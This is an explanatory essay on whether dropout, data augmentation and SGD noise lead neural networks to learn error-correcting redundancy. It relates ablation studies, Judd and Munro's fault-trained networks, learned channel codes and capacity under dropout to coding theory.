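# Does training with dropout, data augmentation and SGD noise produce error-correcting redundancy in neural networks?

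## What would count as error-correcting redundancy?

An artificial neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections based on examples. Most training procedures involve some randomness. They may switch off parts of the network at random, alter the examples, or estimate each correction from a small random sample of the data. Engineers do this mainly to save computation or to stop the network from memorising its examples. A common belief is that the randomness also makes the network store and compute things more than once, so that it keeps working when a part of it fails, much as an error-correcting code protects a message on a noisy line.

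*Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) states the belief as a theorem. According to its proof sketch, every neuron is absent some of the time during training, so the others must learn to produce correct outputs without it. Each neuron therefore ends up carrying only a portion of the information, and only that portion is lost if the neuron is removed. These two steps describe different networks. Removing a neuron does no harm if the others can produce the correct output without it, but if no other neuron carries its portion of the information, the network cannot restore what it loses. Only the first case resembles an error-correcting code, and distinguishing the two requires vocabulary from both machine learning and coding theory.

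### Units, layers and gradients

A neural network consists of artificial neurons, called units, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel, the last layer gives the answer, and the layers between them are called hidden layers. Each unit after the first layer multiplies the outputs y of the previous layer by its weights w, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w·y + b). A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

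The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. Its gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many thousands of times. No one specifies what a hidden unit should represent, so what it computes, and whether a second unit computes the same thing, depends on which weight changes lowered the loss during training.

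### How noise enters a training step

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to prevent co-adaptation, where a unit is useful only in combination with several other specific units. For each training example, dropout multiplies every unit's output by a random 0 or 1, so the next layer receives zeros from the dropped units and the gradient flows only through the remaining units. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, write p for the probability of keeping a unit, and often got the best results by keeping half of the hidden units and 80 per cent of the input units. A network with n units has 2ⁿ thinned versions, which all share the same weights, and each example trains one of them. After training, all the units return and every outgoing weight is multiplied by p, which keeps the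 average input to the next layer the same. Baldi and Sadowski (2014), in *The Dropout Learning Algorithm*, proved that for a single unit that only adds up its inputs, with p at one half, this rule gives exactly the mean output of all the thinned versions. In deep non-linear networks the match is approximate.

Data augmentation changes the network's inputs. It may shift, crop, mirror or recolour an image while keeping the correct label the same. The network therefore trains on many versions of one example, and its loss is lowest when it gives the same answer for all of them. Data augmentation overlaps with dropout. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) places dropout in a broader family of methods that deliberately corrupt the training data to stabilise predictions, and dropout on the input layer of an image network amounts to deleting random pixels. Baldi and Sadowski trace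 the practice of adding noise to a network's inputs or weights back to the 1980s.

The true gradient is an average over all the training examples, and computing it at every step would take a lot of computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it by averaging the gradients of a small random batch of B examples. SGD noise is the difference between this estimate and the true gradient. It averages to zero over many draws, and its variance is roughly proportional to 1/B.

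These kinds of noise disturb different things. Dropout removes units while the network computes its answer, so the loss that training minimises already includes the effect of missing units. Augmentation keeps every unit but changes their values together, through the input. SGD noise doesn't disturb the computation on each example and only makes the weights fluctuate during training. Dropout therefore has the most direct link to redundancy. For the other two, the argument also needs a reason why tolerating altered images or fluctuating weights should protect a network against the loss of a unit. In practice, the kinds of noise are also combined. The original dropout networks were trained by SGD on small batches, so an experiment to isolate the effect of dropout has to hold the batches fixed.

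### Transformers and ablation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. The stream starts as a representation of the token itself. In each layer, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers read from the stream and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions by computing how much each earlier position matters for the current one and adding a weighted mix of information from those positions. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of the units described above. At the end, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

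Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so removing an attention head removes its term from the sum. It also changes the input to every later component, and some of those components may then produce different outputs.

Researchers study such consequences by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output in a trained network and measuring what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text. The choice affects the result, because the component may never output zero in normal use, and later layers can then go wrong because the value is unfamiliar as well as because information is missing. Computer scientists took the method from neuroscience. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied it to two image-classifying networks, found that some of the internal representations were redundant,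 and examined how well damaged networks recover when training resumes. That kind of recovery is relearning, whereas an error-correcting code restores the lost value at once, by rules fixed before the damage.

### The repetition code and minimum distance

The simplest error-correcting code repeats everything. MacKay (2003), in his textbook on information theory, takes a noisy disk drive that flips each stored bit with probability 0.1. An encoder writes 000 in place of 0 and 111 in place of 1. A decoder reads the three bits back and takes a majority vote. The vote fails when two or three of the copies flip. Exactly two can flip in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, and all three flip with probability 0.001, so the total is

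3(0.01)(0.9) + 0.001 = 0.028.

The error rate has fallen from 10 per cent to just under 3 per cent, but the disk holds only a third as much.

If the drive erases bits instead of flipping them, and the reader can see which ones are gone, a single surviving copy is enough to recover the message. The message is lost only if all three copies are erased, which happens with probability 0.001. The same three copies fail 28 times less often against erasures than against flips, because the decoder has to locate a flip before it can correct it.

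Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, gave this a general form. He was prompted by relay failures in two computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. The computers had 8,900 relays between them and early on suffered two or three relay failures a day. They could detect a failure, but when they ran unattended overnight, the computation often stopped as a result. Hamming defined the distance between two codewords as the number of positions in which they differ. The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. For the code with the words 000 and 111, d is 3.

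A code with minimum distance d can correct up to d−1 erasures, or up to (d−1)/2 flips, rounded down. After d−1 erasures, any two codewords still differ in at least one surviving position, so only one codeword fits what is left. To correct flips, the damaged word must remain closer to the right codeword than to any other, which requires fewer than d/2 flips. Three copies therefore survive two erasures or one flip. Two copies survive one erasure but no flips, because a disagreement between them doesn't show which copy is right.

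Copying is also an inefficient way to increase distance. Hamming constructed a code that protects four bits with three check bits, each of which makes the number of ones even over a different set of positions. This code has the same minimum distance as the repetition code, 3, but four sevenths of its bits carry the message instead of one third. In Hamming's own example, an error in the fifth bit changes the codeword 0111100 to 0111000. The first and third checks then fail, and the second holds. Written from right to left, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the results give 101, which is 5 in binary, so the decoder flips the fifth bit back.

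None of the check bits in this code is a copy of a message bit, so a search for identical units in a neural network could miss a very efficient kind of redundancy. The check bits correct errors only when a decoder applies the checks. A network has no separate decoder, so the layers after the damage would have to do the decoding. Whether networks with unreliable units ever learn such codes is an empirical question.

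Srivastava and colleagues argued that making many copies of each hidden unit would be a poor way for a network to protect itself from dropout, for the same reason that replica codes are a poor way to deal with a noisy channel. They expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things. They also expected dropout to push each unit towards features that are useful on their own, without other units to correct its mistakes. Taken literally, that is a prediction of *less* error correction between units, contrary to the popular belief. They offered the analogy that ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts. The small conspiracies are redundant as a set, even if no two are alike.

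### Four things that go by the name of redundancy

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from using the word "redundancy" for four different arrangements. We can distinguish them with a toy example in which a later layer needs the value 10 from the layer before it.

In the simplest arrangement, one unit supplies the 10, and small changes in the input move it only to 9.8 or 10.1, which doesn't change the answer. This tolerance of small perturbations is valuable, but a network can have it without redundancy. Here no other unit supplies the value, so deleting this one would drop it to 0.

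Ten units may instead each contribute 1 to a sum of 10. If one fails, the sum falls to 9, and an error of a tenth may be too small to change the answer. The damage is mild because each unit's share is small, but nothing restores the sum to 10. If the ten units carry ten separate facts, losing one unit destroys one fact completely. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* describes this kind of limited but uncorrected damage in the second half of its proof sketch.

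Two units can also compute the 10 independently, as duplicate paths that are always active, with a later layer taking the larger value. If either unit is removed, the result is still exactly 10. Hamming contrasted a telephone exchange, which has many parallel and more or less independent paths, with a digital computer, where a single long path uses the same equipment repeatedly and one failure usually stops everything. Duplicate paths make a network somewhat like the exchange. As their minimum distance implies, two copies protect against a missing value but not always against a wrong one. If one unit wrongly outputs 25, the later layer picks 25, and correcting the error would take a third copy and a vote.

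In the last arrangement, a backup, one unit supplies the 10 and a second stays at 0 until the first one fails. This needs no separate mechanism to detect the failure. Let a be the output of the first unit and let b be a second calculation of the same quantity. The backup unit computes b − a and turns negative results into zero, and the later layer adds the result to a. The sum is 10 + 0 in the intact network and 0 + 10 when the first unit is ablated. Since a + max(0, b − a) equals the larger of a and b, a backup can compute exactly the same function as a pair of duplicates. The two arrangements look different before the damage, because the backup seems idle and removing it alone changes nothing. Researchers call it self-repair when later components of a language model change their contribution after an ablation and so reduce the loss.

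Biologists also distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, a distinction that cuts across the last two arrangements. *Degeneracy*, an article on robustness in biological systems, defines redundancy as identical components with identical functions, and degeneracy as components whose functions overlap only in part. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, on the immune system, illustrates the difference with two boats, one with twin engines and the other with sails and oars. The oars can bring the second boat home when the wind drops, though they look nothing like sails and don't perform equally well. A component in a neural network may likewise take over from another that it does not resemble.

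### Three tests

A claim that training noise produces error-correcting redundancy must pass three tests, and much of the evidence people offer for it is relevant to only one of them.

A claim that a network survives the loss of parts has to specify how many parts are removed, how they are chosen, and how much lost accuracy counts as survival. Minimum distance gives a guarantee for the worst choice of losses, while most experiments with networks remove units at random and report an average, which is a much weaker test. Wide networks do well on this weaker test. In *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019), removing half of the units from every layer of networks with 12,800 units raised the classification error by 0.35% for a two-layer network on handwritten digits and by 3.6% for a four-layer network on small colour photographs.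 Narrower networks lost more accuracy.

A network can survive the removal of a component without being redundant, because the component may have been irrelevant or its contribution too small to matter. Joint ablation helps to separate these cases. If removing component A or component B alone lowers accuracy by one point, but removing both lowers it by forty, each was compensating for the loss of the other. If removing both lowers accuracy by about two points, they made separate small contributions, and if it has no effect, the task needed neither. To distinguish a backup from a duplicate, the experimenter also has to record whether B's output changes when A is removed. Error correction in the strict sense also requires the right value to reappear somewhere downstream. A correct final answer is weaker evidence, because the answer can stay correct even when a large internal error remains.

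Testing whether networks have less redundancy when trained without the noise requires comparing networks of the same size, trained on the same data to similar accuracy, that differ only in the noise. Setting p to 1 removes dropout, and training on the original examples removes augmentation. SGD noise is harder to remove because that requires computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step, so many experimenters only reduce it by using larger batches. The width result above does not answer this question because it compares networks of different sizes. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017) comes nearer. Among its digit-recognising networks, only those with dropout rates of 0.20 and 0.30 could lose a neuron under a strict limit of 0.03 on the output error. This result compares networks trained with more and less noise, but it does not show why those networks tolerated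 the loss.

*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) directly measures redundant information in the hidden layers. Redundancy increased with more dropout, both in networks that learned to copy a bit and in networks that learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. This is a positive result on the third test for dropout on tasks this small. It doesn't show whether later layers use the redundant information when a unit is missing.

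## Do networks with unreliable units learn error-correcting codes?

Networks with unreliable units can learn error-correcting codes, at least when the networks are very small and only have to pass on a message. In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes*, Judd and Munro (1992) made the units of one hidden layer fail at random during training, then examined the patterns the layer had learned. They prescribed no code and added nothing to the loss to reward redundancy. Despite the networks' size, this is an unusually direct test of the popular belief that training noise produces error-correcting redundancy, because they measured the distances between codewords as well as the accuracy of the output.

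### A network as a communication channel

Judd and Munro used the encoder task, a standard exercise of the 1980s. Only one of a network's eight inputs is active at a time, and the network has to activate the matching one of its eight outputs. If the hidden layer between them has only three units, each of which can be on or off, it has eight possible patterns, one per input. Earlier experiments had shown that networks can learn to use all the patterns of such a small layer. But every pattern then stands for an input, so if one unit gives the wrong value, the output layer receives the valid pattern for a different input. The code therefore has minimum distance 1 and can't correct any errors.

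The network closely resembles a communication system. The active input is the symbol to be sent, the weights into the hidden layer are the encoder, and the resulting hidden pattern is the codeword. The hidden layer is also the channel, because errors occur there. The weights out of the hidden layer are the decoder, and the active output is the received symbol.

The hidden units in these experiments have outputs r between −1 and +1. When a unit misfires, its output is multiplied by −1, so 0.9 becomes −0.9, which is a flip and not an erasure. If a unit misfires with probability p, its average output is

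(1 − p)r + p(−r) = (1 − 2p)r.

At p = 0.5 the average is zero and the unit carries no information. Judd and Munro chose this rule because it matches the binary channels of coding theory. They also mentioned the alternative of setting the output to zero, as dropout later did.

When a unit misfires, the wrong value affects the output and raises the loss if the decoder depends on that unit. The training rule also uses the wrong value to adjust the unit's outgoing weights, since each adjustment is proportional to the unit's output. A decoder that relies on a single unit therefore receives contradictory corrections, while one that pools evidence from many units can still reach the right answer on most trials. Gradient descent can therefore lower the loss by moving the codewords apart, although whether it succeeds in doing so depends on the network and the training.

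### What the faults changed

In the first experiment, Judd and Munro trained four networks with eight inputs, 30 hidden units and eight outputs (8-30-8), at fault rates of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. They tested each network at fault rates from 0.05 to 1, with 1,000 random trials per point, and counted an answer as correct if the most active output was the right one. The networks trained with more faults performed better when faults occurred. Because one network trained without faults, the experiment provides the comparison needed to support a claim about training noise, but a single network at each rate is limited evidence.

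It also concerns typical rather than worst-case damage. At a rate of 0.3, nine of the 30 units misfire on average. A code needs a minimum distance of 19 to guarantee recovery from any nine flips, but eight codewords of length 30 cannot have a minimum distance above 17. Any success a network has at that rate therefore depends on most sets of nine flips being less harmful than the worst one.

Judd and Munro presented this result as support for a claim about training with faults that Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay had made in 1990, in *Fault tolerance in artificial neural networks*. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, by another group, examined two families of networks and found that neither was inherently tolerant of lost units, but that intermittent random faults during training could improve their tolerance dramatically. It also found that tolerance depended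 on the training algorithm and even on the initial state of the network, so comparing only a few networks can mislead. Clay and Séquin reported in 1992 that training with faults also improved generalisation, meaning performance on new examples. Engineers therefore knew of both benefits now associated with dropout about twenty years before dropout was named.

Judd and Munro also examined the code itself. They trained 16-30-16 networks at fault rates from 0 to 0.4, with 100 networks at each rate, and measured the distance between every pair of hidden patterns. Both the average and the minimum distance grew with the fault rate. This is much better evidence than the first experiment provided, because the results are averaged over many random starts and rule out the possibility that the noise had only taught the output layer to cope with an unchanged set of patterns.

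For fault rates above 0.25, the minimum distance lay between the Gilbert and Elias bounds for 16 codewords of length 30. Some code is certain to reach the Gilbert bound, and no code can exceed the Elias bound. A distance between the two is good but not necessarily the best possible. The 15-bit simplex code has 16 codewords that all differ from one another in exactly eight positions. Writing each codeword twice gives length 30 and a minimum distance of 16, which is the maximum for a code of this size. The scale of Judd and Munro's plot ends at 14, so on average their networks fell short of that maximum.

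Judd and Munro also noticed that networks reliably converged faster with fault rates between 0.05 and 0.15 than with none. A little noise therefore did not slow learning, at least in a task with so many spare units. The networks had 30 units to encode 16 messages, which need only four bits.

Two further results show that the codes adapted to the kind of noise, not just its amount. In 4-10-4 networks, Judd and Munro varied how often one of the four inputs appeared, from 5 to 50 per cent of the time, and kept the other three equally common. As the chosen input became more frequent, its hidden pattern moved away from the other three, and those three moved closer together. This makes sense because confusing a common input causes more errors in total than confusing a rare one. They then made units misfire only when the chosen input was present. Its pattern was now farther from the others even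 when all four inputs were equally common. A network that spread its patterns evenly would have shown neither effect.

### Six unreliable units and two reliable ones

The most instructive of Judd and Munro's networks has only four messages and six unreliable units. On each trial up to two units may misfire, at most one among the first three and at most one among the last three. A code that had to survive two flips anywhere would need a minimum distance of 5, and only two codewords of length six can be that far apart. The restriction on where the faults fall makes room for four:

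000000, 000111, 111000, 111111.

Here 0 and 1 stand for the two signs of a unit's output. Each half of a codeword repeats one bit three times, so a majority vote within each half corrects the single fault that can occur there. The whole code has a minimum distance of 3, which guarantees the correction of only one flip. It can correct two here because the faults are known to fall in different halves. If two flips hit the same half, 000000 could become 110000, and the vote would return 111000, the wrong message.

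Decoding is harder than it looks. Suppose an output unit should switch on for the message 000000 and stay off for the other three. It has to switch on for 100100 and for 010010, because each has one fault in each half. It has to stay off for 110000, which is 111000 with one fault, and for 000110, which is 000111 with one fault. But if we add these words position by position, we get

100100 + 010010 = 110110 = 110000 + 000110.

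An output unit without a hidden layer in front of it can only compute a weighted sum of the six values and compare it with a threshold. The two pairs of words have the same total, so the unit's two sums for the first pair add up to the same number as its two sums for the second. The unit therefore cannot put both sums for the first pair above the threshold and both for the second below it, as it would need to. Judd and Munro reached the same conclusion from the symmetry of the permitted faults, because any straight boundary that encloses all nine permitted double faults must enclose all 15 possible ones.

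Adding two hidden units that never misfired between the six unreliable units and the output solved the problem. One can take the majority vote of the first three unreliable units and the other that of the last three, because a majority vote is a weighted sum with a threshold. The output layer then receives two clean bits and can identify each of their four combinations with another weighted sum. The trained 4-6-2-4 network learned this kind of solution, with each half of the unreliable layer holding three copies of one bit.

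However, the impossibility result is narrower than Judd and Munro's account suggests. It holds when each output unit switches on or off independently of the others. One layer of weights is enough if we take the largest of the four outputs, as they did when they scored the 8-30-8 networks. Each output can count the positions in which the received word agrees with its own codeword, which is a weighted sum. For 100100, the codeword 000000 scores 4 and the others score 3, 3 and 2, so the right message is chosen. For 110000, 000000 again scores 4, but 111000 scores 5 and is correctly chosen. No fixed threshold can work, because the output for 000000 should switch on in the first case and stay off in the second, though its score is 4 in both. Comparing the outputs works every time, and most modern classifiers choose their answer this way.

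The example contains a decoder that we can follow by hand. Part of the unreliable layer loses the right value, and the two units after that layer recover it. Noise during training was enough to produce error correction in this strict sense.

### Codes learned over noisy channels

In the 4-6-2-4 network, the redundancy consisted of plain copies. Judd and Munro's experiments don't show whether a network would find anything as efficient as Hamming's check bits. Communications engineers answered this question when they used neural networks to search for new codes for radio links.

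O'Shea and Hoydis (2017), in *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, treated the transmitter, channel and receiver as a single autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. Most autoencoders compress their input and so remove redundancy, but O'Shea and Hoydis pointed out that this one often adds redundancy so that the message can survive a noisy layer. Their main example sends one of 16 messages as seven numbers. The channel adds a random amount to each number, and the receiver estimates the probability of each message. After training, the system misidentified messages as often as Hamming's code with the best possible decoder, which picks the codeword most likely to have produced the received values.

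The design includes a layer, absent from ordinary networks, that fixes the total energy of the seven numbers (the sum of their squares). Without it, the transmitter could have made its outputs so large that the added noise no longer mattered, and it would have needed no redundancy. Whether noise produces a code therefore depends on whether the network has an easier way to protect its signal. Larger outputs could not protect the signal in Judd and Munro's network either, because its units could not exceed 1 and a sign change hurts a large output more than a small one. They also don't protect against dropout, which sets a unit's output to zero whatever its size.

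O'Shea and Hoydis also found that larger batches improved accuracy. Noise in the channel made a code worthwhile, but the additional gradient noise from smaller batches seems to have hindered training.

There is a theoretical reason to expect good codes from this method. *Autoencoder-Based Error Correction Coding for One-Bit Quantization* (2019) states a theorem for networks that, like this one, have one input per message and output a probability for each message. Under the theorem, minimising the usual training loss gives the same encoder and decoder as solving the optimisation problem used in coding theory. The theorem assumes perfect training, which the paper describes as challenging or impossible, so it doesn't show that training in practice will find this encoder and decoder.

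Seven real numbers aren't a binary codeword, so the 2017 result showed equal performance and not an equal code. The closest modern counterpart to Judd and Munro's experiment is Ninkovic and Vukobratovic (2025), in *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training*. They too sent one of 16 messages through seven units and made errors by multiplying outputs by −1, with a probability between 0.06 and 0.1. For the first 95 of 150 passes through the training data the units could take any value between −1 and +1, and after that only the two extremes. (Training on two-valued outputs from the start tends to fail, because a function that jumps from −1 to +1 has no useful gradient.)

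The learned code was Hamming's, up to a fixed pattern of sign changes applied to every codeword. Each codeword had seven others at distance 3, seven at distance 4 and one at distance 7, as in the original. After a shift that turned one codeword into all zeros, the code was also linear, meaning that adding any two codewords bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gave another codeword. Nothing in the training procedure required linearity. On Hamming's own codewords, the learned decoder worked as well as a comparison with all 16 of them. A network with unreliable units can therefore learn the efficient kind of redundancy, which doesn't rely on copies.

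Ninkovic and Vukobratovic reported that some training runs produced codes with a minimum distance of 2, which is too small to correct every single-bit flip. These codes lost slightly more messages than Hamming's code. The objective was the same in every run, so the outcome also depended on the starting weights and the course of training.

Giving each message its own input unit makes the task much easier than it sounds. Each message then has its own weights, so the encoder can store the 16 codewords like entries in a table, without computing check bits from the message bits. But the number of inputs doubles with each additional message bit, rising from 16 for four bits and reaching about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

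Larger learned codes exist, but their designers build in more of the structure. Elfikky, Rezki and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems*, that simple fully connected autoencoders suit short messages but scale poorly. One of the more successful alternatives, TurboAE, is based on turbo codes, an established family of error-correcting codes. It sends three encoded versions of a message, one of them made from a shuffled copy, and two kinds of decoder take turns refining an estimate over six rounds. Its reliability increases with the length of the message. Because engineers chose in advance to use three versions and a decoder that combines them, TurboAE's success is little evidence of whether redundancy appears on its own. It is also hard to tell what codes trained from end to end have learned, which *Towards Self-Organizing Channel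 Coding in 6G-Enabled IoT Networks* (2026) still lists as an open challenge.

### From transmission to computation

These results show that gradient descent can find an error-correcting code when the noise makes one worthwhile. Extending that conclusion to dropout in an ordinary network takes several more steps, and the first concerns the type of error. If a unit with output r has an outgoing weight w, flipping the output's sign changes the next layer's sum by 2wr, while dropping the unit changes it by only wr. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, likewise found that a failed hidden unit can do much more damage than one whose output goes to zero. A code that corrects t flips can also survive 2t erasures, so the codes in these experiments should do well against missing units. But a code that survives a given number of erasures won't necessarily correct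 the same number of flips. Because erasures require less distance between codewords, dropout puts less pressure on a network to spread them apart.

The encoder task also leaves out most of what a neural network normally does. Its hidden units have nothing to compute and no other use for their spare capacity. Judd and Munro recognised that capacity might run short, and suggested that a system could start with a high fault rate and lower it as it had more to store. The inputs are also all equally unrelated, so pushing every pair of codewords apart does no harm. An image classifier, however, has to treat two photographs of the same cat alike, and benefits from placing them close together. Clay and Séquin's finding on generalisation suggests that the two aims can coexist, but a network that has to satisfy both may end up with much smaller distances between codewords than one that only transmits.

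Size is another obvious gap, since Judd and Munro's largest unreliable layer had 30 units. A less obvious gap is that none of their networks had more than one unreliable layer. In the 4-6-2-4 network, only the six units that misfire hold triple copies. The next two units hold one bit each, with no spare, because they never misfired during training and a spare would not have reduced the error. If either of those two units fails, the output is wrong, even if all the faults in the previous layer have been corrected.

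## What does coding theory predict, and where does the analogy stop?

Coding theory predicts that a layer with dropout rate D can reliably transmit at most a fraction 1 − D of the information it could carry without dropout. The rest of its capacity has to be used for redundancy. This limit holds for every possible code, so it sets the minimum redundancy needed for reliability, but it doesn't show whether training finds a code that comes near that minimum.

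### The capacity of a layer under dropout

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units that each output −1 or +1, and dropout sets each output to zero independently with probability D = 0.5. (Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so D = 1 − p.) A zero can only come from a dropped unit, so each value either arrives intact or is known to be missing. Coding theorists call this an erasure channel.

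Let X be the output of one unit and Y the value that reaches the next layer. The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, which is 1 if the two values are equally likely. Y resolves all of this uncertainty if the unit survives and none of it if dropout removes the unit, so the uncertainty that remains is D·H(X) on average. The information that Y gives about X is the difference,

H(X) − D·H(X) = (1 − D)H(X).

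This is at most 1 − D bits per unit, or 500 bits for the layer.

The limit is about 500 bits because about 500 units survive, and each two-valued unit can hold at most one bit. A code can come close to this limit even when nobody knows in advance which units will survive. One way is to have every unit output the parity of a random selection of message bits, meaning whether the selection contains an odd or even number of ones. Each surviving unit then gives the decoder one equation, and the decoder can almost always recover the message if it has slightly more equations than message bits. A 440-bit message encoded this way fails less than once in 500 passes. Plain copying needs 16 copies of every bit to match that reliability, so the layer has room for only 62 bits.

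If the units output 0 or 1 instead, the next layer can't distinguish a dropped unit from one that output 0. At D = 0.5 the capacity then falls to log₂(1.25), or about 0.32 bits per unit, and the layer can carry at most 322 bits. Units with many possible values lose little capacity to this ambiguity because they can avoid outputting 0. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, proved that a unit that can carry C bits without dropout can carry between (1 − D)log₂(2^C − 1) and (1 − D)C bits with it. For C = 8 the bounds differ by less than 0.1 per cent. For a unit that outputs 0 or 1, C is 1 and the lower bound is zero, because avoiding 0 leaves only one value, which can't convey any information.

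### Polysemantic units and the eigenvalues of a layer

Marshall and Kirchner wanted to explain polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features of the input. Dropping a unit deletes a feature that only that unit encodes, but if the layer spreads each feature over several units, so that each unit helps encode several features, the surviving units can still identify it. The advantage of this redundancy grows with depth. Without it, N successive layers with dropout rate D reduce a capacity of C bits to C(1 − D)^N, so ten layers at D = 0.5 would reduce 1,000 bits to about one. If every layer repairs the losses before the next layer adds more, C(1 − D) bits get through all the layers, which is 500 in this example.

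The protection comes from redundancy, however, and polysemantic units don't guarantee redundancy. Marshall and Kirchner's comparison includes a layer that represents more features than it has units. Its units are polysemantic, but dropout still destroys information because the layer has no spare capacity. Plain copies would protect every feature without making any unit polysemantic. Polysemanticity is linked to how efficient the redundancy is. Each of Hamming's check bits depends on three message bits, so a network that learned such a code would contain units that make little sense on their own.

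Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in trained networks by recording a layer's outputs on many inputs and calculating their covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvalues give how much the outputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If three units each have variance 1, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0 when the units always agree, and 1, 1 and 1 when they are independent. When the eigenvalues fall steeply, the layer's outputs vary mostly along a few of the possible directions.

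Marshall and Kirchner applied this to an image autoencoder built on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and trained it on 50,000 small photographs at various dropout rates. Higher dropout generally made the eigenvalues fall faster, and in the later layers they fell more like a step. Marshall and Kirchner interpret this as a sign of an error-correcting code, though they did not identify the code. They also trained a very deep network to preserve its input under dropout, and estimated that the information did not shrink exponentially from layer to layer. This is better evidence of error correction, though the task was designed to require it. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the eigenvalues fell slowly at every depth, but we can't tell what dropout did without a version trained at another dropout rate.

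The capacity C(1 − D) is an idealisation that assumes independent units, very long codes, and perfect encoding and decoding. Marshall and Kirchner did not test how close a trained layer comes to it.

The eigenvalues have a more serious weakness, because covariance detects only linear redundancy. If two units output −1 or +1 at random and a third outputs their product, any two of them determine the third, so the layer can lose any one unit without losing information. But no two units are correlated, and the eigenvalues are all 1, as they are for three independent units. The same happens with Hamming's seven-bit code when all 16 messages are equally common, so this test would miss the code that Ninkovic and Vukobratovic's network learned. The test can also give false positives, because a layer that discards most of its input will have steeply falling eigenvalues too.

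### A neuron that tolerates missing inputs

A channel only has to deliver a message, but each unit in a network has to compute something from the values it receives. *CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines what it means for a single neuron to do this reliably. The original neuron takes n inputs x, each −1 or +1, and outputs the sign of w·x − θ, with weights w and threshold θ. An encoder E turns the inputs into m values, also −1 or +1, and a modified neuron with weights v and threshold μ outputs the sign of v·E(x) − μ. The modified neuron is robust to t erasures and s errors if it gives the original neuron's answer for every input, even when an adversary omits any t of the encoded values and negates any s others. Each error counts as much as two erasures, so the relevant total is t + 2s.

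The simplest solution is repetition. The encoder computes the neuron's answer and writes it m times, and the modified neuron adds up the copies. After t erasures and s errors, the sum is m − t − 2s times the right answer, so its sign is correct as long as t + 2s is less than m.

This protects a single neuron very well but is nearly useless for a layer. The encoder has to compute a neuron's output before it can protect it, and every other neuron that reads the same inputs has its own output and needs its own copies. A layer of 1,000 neurons with five copies each would read 5,000 values, even if the previous layer had only 100 units. Raviv and colleagues therefore looked for a single encoding that works for all the neurons in a layer.

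For neurons whose weights are all −1 or +1, one extra value is enough to protect the output against any single erasure. For example, suppose a neuron outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃, with zero counting as positive. For the inputs 1, −1 and 1, the sum is −1. If x₂ is erased, the sum becomes 0 and the output is wrong. Adding the product r = x₁x₂x₃, which is −1 here, makes the sum −2. Erasing x₂ then leaves −1, so the output is still correct. The same r works for every such neuron in the layer, with its sign adjusted for each neuron, while copying all n inputs would take n extra values.

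The protection requires little redundancy because it covers only one erasure and no errors, whereas dropout at D = 0.5 removes about 500 of 1,000 inputs at once. The product of all the inputs is a parity, which a single threshold neuron can't compute, so the network needs additional units to produce it. Raviv and colleagues added these parts by hand and did not change the training procedure.

### Computing with nothing but unreliable units

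Judd and Munro's triple code relied on two decoding units that never misfired. The problem is harder if every unit is unreliable, including those that do the correcting. Computer scientists call a solution to this harder problem fault tolerance, to distinguish it from error correction. John von Neumann solved a version of it for logic gates in 1956. He replaced each gate with a bundle of gates and a majority vote, and showed that the resulting circuit can be as reliable as one likes if each gate fails with less than some critical probability. This holds even though faulty gates carry out the vote. For circuits made of two-input NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, the critical probability is about 0.09.

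Neurons are harder to protect by repetition because their outputs can be slightly wrong as well as missing. Averaging N copies of a value with random noise of size σ reduces the noise only to σ/√N, whereas the chance of losing all N copies to independent erasures falls exponentially. Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues overcame this limit in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022) by using grid codes, which neuroscientists have found in the cells that track an animal's position.

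A grid code represents a number by its position within several repeating cycles. With cycles of length 3, 5 and 7, the number 8 becomes the remainders 2, 3 and 1. If we know the number is between 0 and 14, any two remainders identify it, so the third is redundant. In the neural version, the remainders are noisy. Each is compatible with many numbers, and the decoder adds up the evidence from all the cycles for each candidate. This evidence accumulates at the right number and tends to cancel elsewhere.

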